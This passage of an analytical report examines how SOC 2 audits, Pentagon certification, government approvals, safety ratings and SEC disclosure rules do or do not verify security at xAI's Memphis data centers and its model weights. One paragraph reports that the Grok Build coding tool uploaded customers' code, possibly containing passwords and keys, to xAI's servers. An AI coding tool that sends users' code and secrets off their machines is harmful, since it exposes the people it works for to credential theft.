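SOC 2 is the most widely recognized check in the table. An accounting firm compares a company's controls with a common set of criteria for security and, optionally, for other matters such as availability and confidentiality. A Type I report covers the design of the controls on one date, while a Type II report also covers whether they worked over a period, usually three to twelve months. Customers often demand Type II because it is harder to prepare for at short notice.

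A SOC 2 report covers only the system that the company describes to the accountants. The criteria include physical access. If xAI defined the system as its API and some of the API's servers were in Memphis, the accountants should have tested the badge and door controls there. If the API ran on rented machines, they could have relied largely on the cloud provider's own report. A definition limited to customer services could also leave out the halls where xAI trains its models, which hold the newest weights. The public cannot read the definition, because xAI makes its certificates and reports available only to customers who have signed a nondisclosure agreement, through an online trust center.

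xAI's bug bounty runs through HackerOne, the platform to which it referred GitGuardian in 2025. Such programs generally forbid participants to break into buildings, deceive staff or disrupt a running service, so they are a poor test of guards and cabling. An outsider might still find a Memphis system that xAI had mistakenly exposed to the internet.

SpaceX told investors that it has to meet the Pentagon's Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification. Depending on how sensitive the information is, a supplier assesses itself or is assessed by an outside assessor or the Pentagon. The higher levels build on NIST 800-171, which may be why xAI chose that standard. The certification covers the systems that handle the government's information, so SpaceX could hold a valid certificate for its rocket business that does not cover Colossus. Some of its contracts also require security clearances for buildings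 and staff, but SpaceX does not list the buildings.

Federal agencies have approved Grok for a growing range of uses. In September 2025 the General Services Administration, which buys for the government, agreed to offer it for 42 cents per agency. In early 2026 the Pentagon agreed to use it on classified networks. Such an approval covers a particular version of the service and the computers that run it, so if a government network holds its own copy of Grok, assessors don't need to visit the site where xAI trained it.

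Senator Elizabeth Warren questioned both the Pentagon's original contract with xAI and its later decision on classified networks. She was concerned about Grok's record of false and antisemitic answers, Musk's possible access to government data, and whether the model could leak sensitive information. The Pentagon's answers would help in assessing security at Memphis only if they showed where the government's version of Grok runs or who can change it before delivery.

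The public ratings depend mostly on documents. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* credited xAI and four other developers with fuller frameworks than before, but found that the frameworks had "weak teeth" and sometimes lacked genuinely independent audits. The institute campaigns for stricter control of AI, but xAI's own documents support this criticism. In its December framework, xAI assigned the periodic audits to "risk owners", the same people it made responsible for reducing the risks.

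Sustainalytics, which rates companies for investors, considers SpaceX's management of environmental, social and governance issues weak, according to Hargreaves Lansdown's *SpaceX (Q3 Results)* (2026). Data privacy and security are among the factors that matter for companies in the sector, but readers can learn little about either from the overall rating, and nothing about a particular site.

All of these checks also go out of date. Hargreaves Lansdown reports that SpaceX expects to have about 3 gigawatts of data center capacity at the end of 2026 and to add another 10 in 2027. An auditor who tested every hall in December 2026 would have seen less than a quarter of the capacity the company plans to run a year later.

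### xAI's replies to critics

About two weeks after xAI published its August 2025 framework, the newsletter ailabwatch argued in *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* that the framework did very little to reduce risk, and suggested that xAI was not thinking seriously about catastrophes. The newsletter singled out the sentence about non-state actors. Its author said xAI had not replied.

The criticism of that sentence is fair in at least one respect, because xAI offered no evidence for its claim. A company can support such a claim without helping attackers, for example by having an independent firm test its defenses and publishing only the firm's overall verdict. xAI took a step in this direction by adding SOC 2 in 2026, but SOC 2 accountants check whether a company follows its procedures and do not try to steal the weights as a criminal group would.

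xAI has responded faster when customers were directly affected. After a researcher reported Grok Build's uploads of customers' code in July 2026, they soon appeared to stop although users had not installed an update, which suggests that xAI had changed something on its own servers. According to Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026), the company said it never keeps code from customers who have agreements against data retention. It also deleted the uploaded data. As Axios points out, this does not remove the risk that somebody saw passwords or keys in the code, so developers may still have to replace them.

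### What SpaceX has to tell investors

SpaceX's June 2026 share filing is unusually informative because it was the first from a company that includes a major AI developer. In *SpaceX US securities filing reveals xAI details, insight into AI regulatory risks*, Swift (2026) called an earlier version one of the most significant views into the legal issues of running such a business. However, most of the filing's cybersecurity language is standard. SpaceX writes that there is "no assurance" its security procedures will be effective, but a company with excellent procedures would write the same.

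SpaceX writes that attackers with large resources try to disrupt or enter its computer systems or those of its suppliers, and that they "in some cases succeed". It does not make clear whether the successful attacks hit SpaceX or a supplier, and it gives no date, place or method. SpaceX therefore admits that some serious attacks have worked, but this is not evidence of a break-in at Colossus.

SpaceX also warns that an outage at "a data center or ground station" could affect how it commands its spacecraft, plans missions and receives data from them. It does not name the data center. If any of this work runs in Memphis, the site matters to the rocket business as well as to AI. SpaceX also tells investors that its close ties to the American military could lead foreign adversaries to target its facilities. That warning applies to Colossus 2 more than to most of the company's buildings, since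 the government has told a court that Grok supports military operations.

The most specific disclosures concern legal disputes. In February 2026 the Irish Data Protection Commission opened an inquiry into whether xAI had complied with European privacy law when Grok processed people's data on X. MLex, a legal news service, reported in August that SpaceX had set aside more than $350 million for probable litigation costs in cases over privacy, sexualized fake images and intellectual property. A reserve is stronger evidence than a warning because accounting rules require one only when a company considers a loss probable and can estimate it. But these cases concern how Grok used data and what it produced, and none is known to involve a break-in at a data center.

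Since its share sale, SpaceX has also had to follow the disclosure rules that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2023. A listed company must report a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. The company must make that decision without unreasonable delay. If SpaceX discovered a theft of weights on a Monday and decided exactly two weeks later that it was material, the report would be due that Friday, 18 days after the discovery.

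The report must describe the nature, scope and timing of the incident and its likely effect on the company. It can omit technical details that would hinder repairs. The US attorney general can delay the report if publishing it would seriously endanger national security or public safety, which is conceivable for a site that the government links to military work.

Many failures would never meet the threshold. SpaceX had revenue of $14.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026, so a stolen batch of chips or a few hours of downtime could be too small to matter to investors. The theft of an unreleased model or a tenant's weights would be much more likely to meet it, because it could cost SpaceX its largest customers. The rule does not help if nobody notices the theft. The rule also did not apply to xAI when the two API keys leaked in 2025, because the company was still private.

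The SEC also requires companies to describe in each annual report how they manage cybersecurity risks, whether they use outside assessors and how the board supervises the work. SpaceX's first such description is due by the end of March 2027, in its report for 2026. The rule covers the company as a whole, so SpaceX can comply without mentioning Memphis.
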